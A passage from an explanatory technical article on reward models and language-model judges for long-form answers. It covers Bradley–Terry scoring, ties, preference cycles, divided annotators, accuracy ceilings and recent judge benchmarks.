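They also tried training the model on its own best sessions, selected for covering the rubrics and citing relevant sources. This helped slightly at first, but after reinforcement learning the model did worse on two of the tests than one that had skipped this stage.

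Imitation can also make long answers worse. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, collected sessions from an open research model, Tongyi DeepResearch, and had GPT-5.2 polish its reports. They kept a report only if a judge model scored it at least about 90% as high as a reference report written by another language model. A smaller model then added citations, using the record of what the teacher model had read.

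Training on these sessions improved results on most tests with checkable answers, but it lowered scores on open-ended reports below the original model's. Reinforcement learning later raised those scores substantially. The drop may be partly due to the teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, which scored 40.5 on one report-writing test, against 48.2 for the finished QUEST model. The original model may therefore have had little to gain from copying it. Shao and colleagues' small model, by contrast, had started far behind its teacher, GPT-5.

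## How comparisons become a score

Training a reward model on comparisons requires a rule that links scores to choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced this model in 1929 to measure playing strength, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026).

The model gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that its chance of winning is proportional to that strength. If answer A "beats" answer B whenever an annotator prefers A, then

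P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

An answer three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. Strengths can't be negative, which is awkward for a neural network, so researchers write each strength as exp(r) and call r the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1 point, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. Gaps add up, so if answer A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, then A should be preferred to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

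The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a simple account of how people choose. Suppose that an annotator's impression of each answer is its score plus random noise, and that the annotator picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise is independent for each answer and follows the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula. Normally distributed noise gives a very similar model, which Thurstone proposed. Both models assign each answer a single score that holds for every annotator and treat any disagreement as noise.

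### Learning from one comparison

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. Let p be the predicted probability that A beats B. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ if they declared a tie, which gives each answer half a win. The loss for that comparison, called the cross-entropy, is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the crow answer about leaving food in the same spot and 0.2 to the lively account of how clever crows are. The gap is 1, so p is 0.73. For each possible verdict, the table shows the loss and y − p, which is how strongly that verdict pushes the gap up or down.

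| Annotator's verdict | Loss | Push on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first answer is better | 0.31 | +0.27 |
| The second answer is better | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| Tie | 0.81 | −0.23 |

An unexpected verdict changes the model almost three times as much as an expected one. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so a tie pulls them together. Training computes the loss for every comparison and adjusts the network to reduce the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

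WebGPT and GopherCite both treat ties this way. The method is simple, but a pair that everyone considers equal then has the same effect on the scores as a pair on which annotators split evenly. Older statistical models, such as those of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), give ties their own probability. Xu and colleagues removed the ties when they trained their own models on WebGPT's comparisons, which avoids the problem but discards about a quarter of the data.

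### Building the reward model

A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the score. The rest of the network keeps what it has learned about language, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough.

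WebGPT's reward model takes a question and one answer with its references as input. Nakano and colleagues trained the final versions on around 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The answers came from models of various sizes and stages of training, because the developers had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate earlier answering models and wanted to reuse them. They built reward models in three sizes to match their policies and trained each for one pass through the data, a length they chose based on accuracy on held-out comparisons.

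GopherCite's reward model has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), while its policy has 280 billion. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, with questions mainly from Natural Questions and ELI5. Its input includes the passage that the answer quotes but not the rest of the page, so that it has the same information as the human raters.

The reward model is also trained to predict whether raters judged an answer both supported and plausible. This second task has its own loss, and training minimizes the average of that loss and the preference loss. When both answers in a pair are bad, the model can learn from the second loss that both fail, since the preference loss only trains it to score the less bad answer higher.

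### What a score means

Adding 5 to the scores of both crow answers doesn't change the formula's prediction, because the gap between them stays the same. Since annotators only compare answers to the same question, the data can't determine the overall level of the scores for any question. The crow answers could all score between 10 and 12 and the baldness answers between −3 and −1, and the predictions would be just as good. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares answers to one question at a time.

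Menick and colleagues compared scores across questions by setting one threshold for all of them. Their system, GopherCite, replied "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below that threshold. When it answered every ELI5 question in their test, raters judged 67% of its answers both supported and plausible. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, that figure rose above 80% of the answers it still gave.

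The comparison loss doesn't explain why this threshold worked. One likely reason is that the same network scores every answer, so an irrelevant quotation may lower the score by a similar amount whatever the question. Another is that the additional loss trained the network on judgments of single answers. A threshold like this needs testing against human ratings before anyone relies on it, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't guarantee that it will work.

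### Other ways to predict a preference

A reward model scores each answer separately. Another kind of preference predictor takes both answers as input and estimates which one people will prefer. Xu and colleagues trained one of each on the same WebGPT comparisons. Their reward model was Longformer, a small network. For the other predictor, they fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to take the question and both answers and output either "Answer1" or "Answer2".

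A language model can also act as a judge by writing its verdict as text, often after explaining its reasons. Researchers call such judges generative reward models, even when they compare two answers without scoring either. Some are general-purpose models following instructions. Developers can also train a judge on human comparisons by minimizing the negative log probability it gives to the verdict that matches the human choice.

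| Predictor | Reads | Produces | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | One answer | A score | Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning |
| Pair predictor | Both answers | A probability that people prefer one of them | Choosing between two answers or comparing two systems |
| Judge that writes a verdict | Usually both answers | Text that names the better answer, often with reasons | The same, and cases where people want to check the reasons |

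A model that reads both answers together can more easily detect when one omits a point the other covers, but the order of the answers can affect its verdict. This can't happen with a reward model, which scores each answer separately. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers in long-form pairs, Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy in predicting human choices fell by 2.0 percentage points and Llama-4-Scout's by 1.7, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Many more verdicts may have changed than these figures suggest, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

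Using a reward model also reduces the number of evaluations. Comparing every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons, while a reward model scores only the 64 answers. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 63 comparisons, but it provides little information about the answers that lose early, and reinforcement learning requires a reward for each of them.

In *RRC* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model and a judge from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same human preferences. The judge was clearly more accurate at picking the better of two responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when it had to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. To get each reward, they used the common method of comparing a new response with a reference response and taking the probability that the judge prefers the new one.

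Wang and colleagues blame the conversion of the judge's probability into a reward. After writing out its reasons, a judge is usually almost certain of its verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. A slightly better response and a far better one then earn nearly the same reward. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which may have little to do with how strongly people prefer the response.

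Their alternative uses only the judge's verdicts. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge compares them with one another, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. On AlpacaEval2, a test of general chat ability, this raised the trained policy's result from 35.8% to 41.3%. They did not test it on long answers with references. A response's reward also depends on the others in its group, so a mediocre response earns a high reward if the others are worse.

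In *IRPM* (2026), Song, Xie and colleagues kept the written reasons but had the judge read one answer at a time, write a critique and end with a score. They trained it on about 21,000 human comparisons by sampling several critiques of each answer and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to every combination of a preferred answer's score and a rejected answer's score. If the preferred answer gets 7 and 6, and the rejected answer gets 6 and 5, the four gaps are 1, 2, 0 and 1. These give probabilities of 73%, 88%, 50% and 73%, and the judge's overall prediction is their average, 71%. The judge came close to the best pairwise judges on tests of picking the better response. Policies trained with it did better than policies trained with pairwise judges, with much less computation.

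Judges that generate text do not always predict preferences better than ordinary reward models. Ordinary reward models ranked highest on *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well models distinguish between responses that suit different preferences. This comparison of existing models reflects differences in their training data as well as their design, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled for training data.

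### When preferences go round in a circle

The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. The scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. The reward model minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that looked at both answers together and correctly predicted 90% for each pair would have a loss of 0.33.

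The formula can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores imply that A beats C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but ten scores have only nine independent gaps between them.

Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. For example, three annotators might rank the same three answers by different criteria. One cares most about support and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares most about completeness and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about clarity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

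Scores can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair of answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues proved this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). They also proved that with three or more annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, assuming that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random and every possible ranking has some chance of occurring.

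If three annotators rank three answers at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes, 12 of which (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so we would expect six or seven cycles among them. At least one cycle is very likely, although about 94% of the groups have none. Real annotators agree much more often than random ones, so their cycles should be rarer. Although the theorem shows that scores can't be perfect, it doesn't imply that they are usually far off.

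Direct evidence of cycles in human preferences is scarce, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of them exists. Measurements of language-model judges are easier to find. The same paper reports more cycles from judges that compare pairs than from judges that score answers one at a time. Asking a judge to reason before comparing made its verdicts more accurate but also produced more cycles. On long-form answers, Jahan and colleagues found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

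Some of these cycles could be accidents, because an unsure judge will sometimes contradict itself. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this explanation on seven language models. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two items from a set of 50, such as jokes, cities to compare by population, or people to sacrifice in an accident. If choices come from one score per item plus independent noise, they must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. When A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule far more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the items stayed the same. However, the items were much shorter than an explanatory answer and the main results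 concern models' choices, so the study provides little evidence about how often people's preferences among long answers form cycles.

One way to deal with cycles is to remove them. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times, count the votes, and look for the ranking that overrules as few votes as possible. In a cycle with votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, they would reverse the 3–2 verdict. This makes sense if the cycle is an accident, but if it comes from a real conflict between criteria, removing it hides that conflict.

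*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead splits the preferences into a part that a ranking can explain and a cyclic part, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In the example where each answer beats the next 90% of the time, the ranking part is zero for all three answers, and the cyclic part is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for each pair. The size of the cyclic part indicates how much a single score leaves out.

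Nash learning from human feedback, an approach introduced by Google DeepMind researchers, does not use scores. It uses a pair predictor to train two policies against each other, each to produce the answer that people would prefer. In the three-way cycle, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues proved that this method settles on a mixture of answers whenever no single answer beats every other by a majority. A policy that only maximizes a score tends to settle on a single answer.

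### When annotators are divided

Suppose that half the annotators prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half prefer it with probability 0.1. Overall, A wins

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

of its comparisons with B. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this overall rate, so the model learns a gap of zero. It would learn the same gap if every annotator were indifferent. Taken separately, the groups have gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. In best-of-n selection, the choice between A and B would then be close to arbitrary, although each annotator cares a good deal about it.

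A different problem arises when a minority of users care much more about a response than the majority do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant care about it very much, but a comparison records only which response a user prefers, not how strongly. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grant, even if the average value of that information across all users is high.

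Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count. This count, also used as a voting rule, is the average rate at which an answer beats the alternatives. The resulting order can differ from the majority's. Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B ranks first by Borda count because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%.

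| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so Liu and colleagues' result implies that some set of scores would match the majority on every pair, but ordinary training does not find it. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B.

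Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that training still ranks answers by their average value when annotators disagree, as long as their departures from the average are random and similar for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. They also proved that, in general, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

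Their own remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Comparisons of A and B alone can't reveal the spread, since equal means give 50% whatever the spreads are. Comparisons with other answers can. Take an answer with a mean of 0 and a spread of 3, and two rivals with means of 1 and −1 and spreads of 0.5. The divisive answer wins 37% of the time against the better rival and 63% against the worse one. An uncontroversial answer with the same mean and a spread of 0.5 wins 8% and 92%. A divisive answer gives itself away by winning and losing too evenly against good and bad rivals alike.

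Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot responses. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model's training data didn't indicate which. The method detected this mix of standards. The responses themselves could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

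They also used the spread to make the scores more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. It favoured the harmful response 32.1% of the time when they used the average score, but 13.4% when they used the score at the bottom 1% of each distribution. With this cautious score, accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A cautious score for long answers could favour explanations that hardly anyone would reject, though it might also favour bland ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

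A distribution can reveal that people are divided, but not which people agree with one another. For that, researchers use mixture models, which assume several groups of annotators with separate scores. If group h makes up a share w_h of the annotators, then

P(A beats B) = the sum over all groups of w_h × P_h(A beats B),

where each P_h follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that group's scores. Two equal groups with gaps of +2.2 and −2.2 reproduce the 50% in the example. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their language models' choices, treating each model as a mixture of several consistent rankings, and it predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

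The results also suggest caution about what the groups represent. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, the method found the equivalent of almost five rankings of cities by population. Populations are facts, so these rankings can't be competing values and may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. In tests on artificial data, the method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

Finding groups of people is harder when the comparisons are anonymous. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the rest rank them in reverse, each answer wins 50% of its comparisons. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the rest reverse that, so separate comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, therefore concludes that identifying hidden groups requires rankings of three or more answers.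 Chawla and colleagues could use pairs because they assumed a particular form for each ranking and had repeated choices on all 1,225 pairs of items, which is more comparisons than long-form answers usually get.

Recording who made each comparison would also help, because several choices by one person show which preferences go together. WebGPT's five most active contractors supplied about half of its data overall. If they also supplied about half of its comparisons, they made roughly 2,000 each, which may be enough to test whether separate scores would predict their choices better than a shared one. The other 51 contractors would have averaged only about 200 each.

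## How often the predictors agree with people

Researchers test a preference predictor on comparisons set aside before training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it picks the same answer as the annotator. If ties are excluded, random guessing scores about 50%.

A predictor can't reach 100% agreement with people, because annotators disagree with each other. If two people choose different answers from the same pair, any prediction will match only one of them. WebGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time.

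### The highest possible accuracy

Suppose that every pair of answers has a majority view, meaning the choice that most annotators would make, and that each annotator independently matches it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both match the majority view or both depart from it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73.

This gives a p of about 0.84, so a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator about 84% of the time. That is higher than the 73% rate at which annotators agree with each other, because either annotator in a pair can depart from the majority, while this predictor never does.

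A predictor that picks the majority's choice in only a share q of pairs has an accuracy of

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With an accuracy of 61%, for example, q is about 66%.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest. Annotators would still agree 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 73% of the time. But even a perfect predictor could only guess on the evenly split pairs, so its accuracy would also be 73%. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs that gives 73% agreement puts the highest possible accuracy between 73% and the 84% calculated for equally hard pairs.

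The calculation also leaves out ties, which WebGPT's 73% includes, and it treats annotators as interchangeable. A predictor given the annotator's identity could learn that person's preferences and might exceed the ceiling.

A predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. These models predicted held-out preferences 62% to 69% of the time, more often than the scientists agreed with each other. The best general-purpose reward model scored between 49% and 55% on the same task, which shows how badly a reward model can do on a kind of judgment it wasn't trained for. The scientists were not judging long-form answers.

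### Trained predictors and the longer answer

Xu and colleagues tested their two trained predictors and a range of untrained measures on held-out WebGPT comparisons and on their own experts' judgments. They also included a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Predictor | Two WebGPT answers (1,923 pairs) | WebGPT against a human answer (637 pairs) | Expert judgments (129 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
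| Longer answer | 57% | 52% | 68% |
| ROUGE | 53% | 53% | 58% |
| Longformer reward model | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Longformer with source documents | 61% | 60% | not tested |
| GPT-3 pair predictor | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| People | 73% | 73% | 80% |

ROUGE needs a reference answer, which the history questions lacked, so its figure for the experts covers only 109 pairs.

On pairs of WebGPT answers, predictors trained on thousands of human choices agreed with people only two to four percentage points more often than a rule that picks the longer answer. The best result, 61%, is between a third and a half of the way from guessing to the ceiling, depending on where in the range the ceiling lies. On the expert judgments, the trained predictors did no better than the length rule. With only 129 pairs, each of those figures could be off by about eight points either way, so the trained predictors could have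 a modest advantage that didn't show up.

The comparison with people is rough because Xu and colleagues removed ties from their test pairs, but took the 73% figure from WebGPT's developers, who measured it on a different sample that included ties. People probably agree more often on pairs without ties, so the real gap may be wider than the table suggests.

The predictors also did poorly when Xu and colleagues tested them on 419 pairs from the study by Krishna and colleagues, each with one human and one machine answer. People had preferred the human answer in 81% of these pairs. The two trained predictors each matched people's choices only 60% of the time, so they often missed this preference.

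Both predictors were small even for 2023. Longformer has 176 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues estimated that their GPT-3 model had 6 billion. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on the same expert data without training them on WebGPT's comparisons. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, agreed with the experts 74.2% of the time, GPT-4o 70.0% and GPT-5 68.9%. The sample is too small to rank these models, but GPT-5 was not clearly better than choosing the longer answer.

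### A million comparisons and nine features

Jahan and colleagues assembled a far larger collection of 1.3 million comparisons covering about 300,000 questions. They drew on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, on existing data for long-form question answering, and on a Stanford dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Their experiments used a sample of 5,074 comparisons, about 70% of which came from forum votes.

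Their simplest predictor measures nine features of each answer, such as completeness and grammar. If f_k(A) is answer A's score on feature k, and w_k is the weight that training gives to that feature, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_k (f_k(A) − f_k(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of nine numbers as the score, so anyone can see what raises the score.

| Feature | Weight |
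| --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If two answers differ only by one point on the five-point coherence scale, the more coherent one should win 64% of the time. The negative weight for relevance is surprising. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but people dislike them. Another possible reason is that the ratings for relevance, coherence and completeness all came from a language model and are probably correlated. A regression can then give one of them a negative weight to correct for the others, even if people like relevant answers.

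The low weight for factuality is also hard to interpret. Forum voters may not check facts, or the automatic fact-checking tool may have measured factuality too poorly for the model to use it.

The nine-feature model matched human choices 68.3% of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash also reached 68.3%, Llama-4-Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%, each by majority vote over three attempts. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine features raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. With about 1,400 test comparisons, differences this small could easily be due to chance. ModernBERT, a small network fine-tuned on the training comparisons, reached 66%.

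The result suggests that the large models' overall verdicts contained little useful information beyond the nine features. It doesn't mean that a simple formula can replace a language model, because language models supplied most of those features. All four predictors may also have been close to the highest agreement the data allowed. Votes on Reddit depend on jokes, timing and who is reading, and nobody measured how often two groups of voters would prefer the same answer.

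The language models' errors were partly systematic. Jahan and colleagues found order effects and preference cycles. GPT-4o also favoured the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people, while Llama-4-Scout was closer to even, at 232 of 431. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3% of its original value, and scrambling a few letters lowered it by about 11%. The second drop isn't clearly a fault, because readers might also mark down an answer with typing errors.

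### Newer judges and expert labels

When a predictor disagrees with forum votes, either the predictor or the label may be wrong. Fan and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty with LFQA-E, a set of 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. The English questions come from Reddit and the Chinese ones from examinations. Annotators received an expert-checked reference answer, picked out its key points, and chose the answer that covered them better or declared a tie. The language models being tested saw the same reference.

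Three other people with doctorates matched the resulting labels 79.9% of the time, averaged over the two languages.

| Predictor | Accuracy on LFQA-E |
| --- | --- |
| People | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 54.0% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Longer answer | 47.7% |

These figures are lower than those in other tests partly because the predictors had three options. GPT-4o identified only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. Removing the ties raised its accuracy to 63.9% and the Skywork reward model's to 57.6%, both still well below human accuracy.

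Disagreement about what makes a good answer explains less of the gap here than for WebGPT, because everyone had the same reference and a fairly narrow task. Fan and colleagues found that most of the language models' mistakes came from misidentifying the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant or false statements.

Training improved the judges considerably. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when its verdict matched the majority of its own attempts on the same comparison. Its accuracy on the English comparisons rose from 60.6% to 68.6%, above GPT-5's 64.8%. It was trained on the test comparisons, though without their labels, so it may not do as well on new ones.

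Zhao and colleagues tested judges on 2,000 votes that researchers cast on SciArena, 500 from each of four disciplines, excluding ties. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, more often than any other judge. GPT-5 scored 63.2% with high reasoning effort and 60.6% with medium. Llama-4-Maverick scored lowest, at 57.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also checked 133 votes from the wider research community by hand. They considered 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. A perfect judge would match all the reasonable votes, about half of the debatable ones and none of the wrong ones, for a total of about 82%, the same as the rate of agreement between researchers. Noise in the votes therefore explains only about half of o3's disagreement with them.

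The same ceiling calculation works for each study that measured agreement between people:

| Comparisons | Agreement between people | Implied ceiling | Best predictor tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of WebGPT answers | 73% | 73–84% | 61% |
| Xu and colleagues' experts | 80% | 80–89% | 74% |
| SciArena | 82% | 82–90% | 65% |

In all three cases the best predictor scores below the lowest possible ceiling, although the gap for the experts is small enough that it could be due to chance.

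Results from 2026 do not show that newer models are always better judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges with experts on several kinds of long text, including two sets of research reports. Each judge scored these reports one at a time, and the researchers checked whether the scores ranked pairs of reports in the same order as the experts did.

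| Judge | First set, no criteria | First set, with criteria | Second set, no criteria | Second set, with criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 69% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 71% | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 72% | 44% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 51% | 56% |

Giving two reports the same score counted as an error unless the experts also rated them equal, so a judge with a figure below 50% didn't necessarily do worse than chance. With a list of criteria, GPT-4o-mini nearly matched the newer models on the first set, but it still scored far below two of them on the second.

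Some newer judges have done better on other material. *AISE-Bench* (2026) includes 173 length-matched pairs of open-ended answers to academic questions. Given both the question and the evaluation criteria, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure isn't the same as accuracy, so the scores aren't directly comparable with SciArena's.

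### Picking the best of four

Best-of-n selection requires finding the best answer in a group, which is harder than choosing between two. In the *Long-form RewardBench* test (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a predictor had to rank one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For mathematical reasoning, the test used ordinary pairs instead.

Accuracy on groups of four isn't directly comparable with accuracy on pairs. Suppose a predictor fails on 25% of the groups. In each failed group, it ranked one to three of the worse responses above the best one. If each group is split into three pairs, each matching the best response with a worse one, its accuracy on those pairs could be anywhere from 75% to about 92%.

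Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 models, including reward models (which they call classifiers) and generative judges, which read all four responses and picked the best.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Question answering | Mathematical reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3 billion parameters) | Reward model | 74.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative judge | 74.6% | 58.0% | 78.4% |
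| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 74.4% | 57.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Reward model | 74.4% | 59.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Generative judge | 73.6% | 58.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | Generative judge | 60.9% | 46.5% | 73.1% |

A reward model with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as some of the strongest language models of mid-2025. Generative judges tended to do better on mathematics, where they could work through the steps before deciding.

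Skywork's 87.5% for question answering is uncertain because the Skywork models' results for question answering and for questions with retrieved documents may have been switched. Both Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored about 86% to 88% on question answering and 57% on questions with retrieved documents. Every other model in the published ranking did better with retrieved documents than on question answering, where none exceeded 62%.

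A more serious limitation is that most of the labels came from language models rather than people. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each question and scored the responses, and Gemini-2.5-pro checked that the chosen response was better than the other three. Only the mathematics labels depended on whether the solution was correct. Chen and colleagues object that using one language model's labels to test others is circular and can build in the first model's biases. GPT-4o scored low despite helping to make the labels, but the test still measures agreement with a particular grading procedure more than agreement with people.

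The preferred responses were also longer on average. In question answering, they averaged 1,463 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with 1,013 for the rejected ones. This difference would have helped a predictor that simply favoured longer responses.

### When the lengths match

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length by comparing only research reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other. Language models scored the reports using detailed criteria. Doctoral students and people with doctorates then removed comparisons where their assessment completely contradicted the models' scores.

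Here generative judges matched the labels much more often than reward models did. On 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 91.9% of the time and Gemini-2.5-flash 81.9%. The Llama-3.1-70B reward model, which had tied with Claude Opus 4 on Long-form RewardBench, agreed 66.3% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model 64.4%.

Removing differences in length may explain part of this reversal, but nobody has isolated its effect. The reports also contain more specialised information and more citations than most responses in Long-form RewardBench. Labels from language models could favour generative judges that make similar judgements, but most labels in Long-form RewardBench also came from models, so this alone can't explain why the two tests gave different results.

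The generative judges were less reliable when they had more reports to read. GPT-4.1 picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time, and the order of the reports changed some judges' accuracy by up to 7 points. Liu and colleagues examined 52 failures by hand and found that 63.5% occurred because the judges used different criteria from those used for the labels. Some of these may be reasonable differences of opinion about what a good report should contain.

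### Scoring one answer at a time

Generative judges lose much of their accuracy when they score each response separately. On Long-form RewardBench, Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 73.6% when it chose among four responses to 40.8% when it scored each one alone. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%. The judges often gave several responses the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a failure.

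Liu and colleagues found the same problem with research reports. Judges were on average 24.8 points more accurate when they compared two reports than when they scored each one separately, because they gave so many reports a score of 80 or 85. An ordinary reward model rarely produces ties because its scores are not limited to round numbers, though a difference between two scores is useful only if it reflects a difference in quality.

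### Finding one false statement

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a predictor would notice a single mistake in an otherwise good answer. To test this, Huang and colleagues generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted a false statement into one copy of each and a similar but true statement at the same place in another. A predictor passed if it preferred the true version. They made similar pairs with harmful and harmless statements, for a total of 7,200 pairs.

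GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as the responses grew longer. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. An older Skywork reward model handled long responses better but did best when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same question and differ only later, so the model learns to give more weight to the later part.

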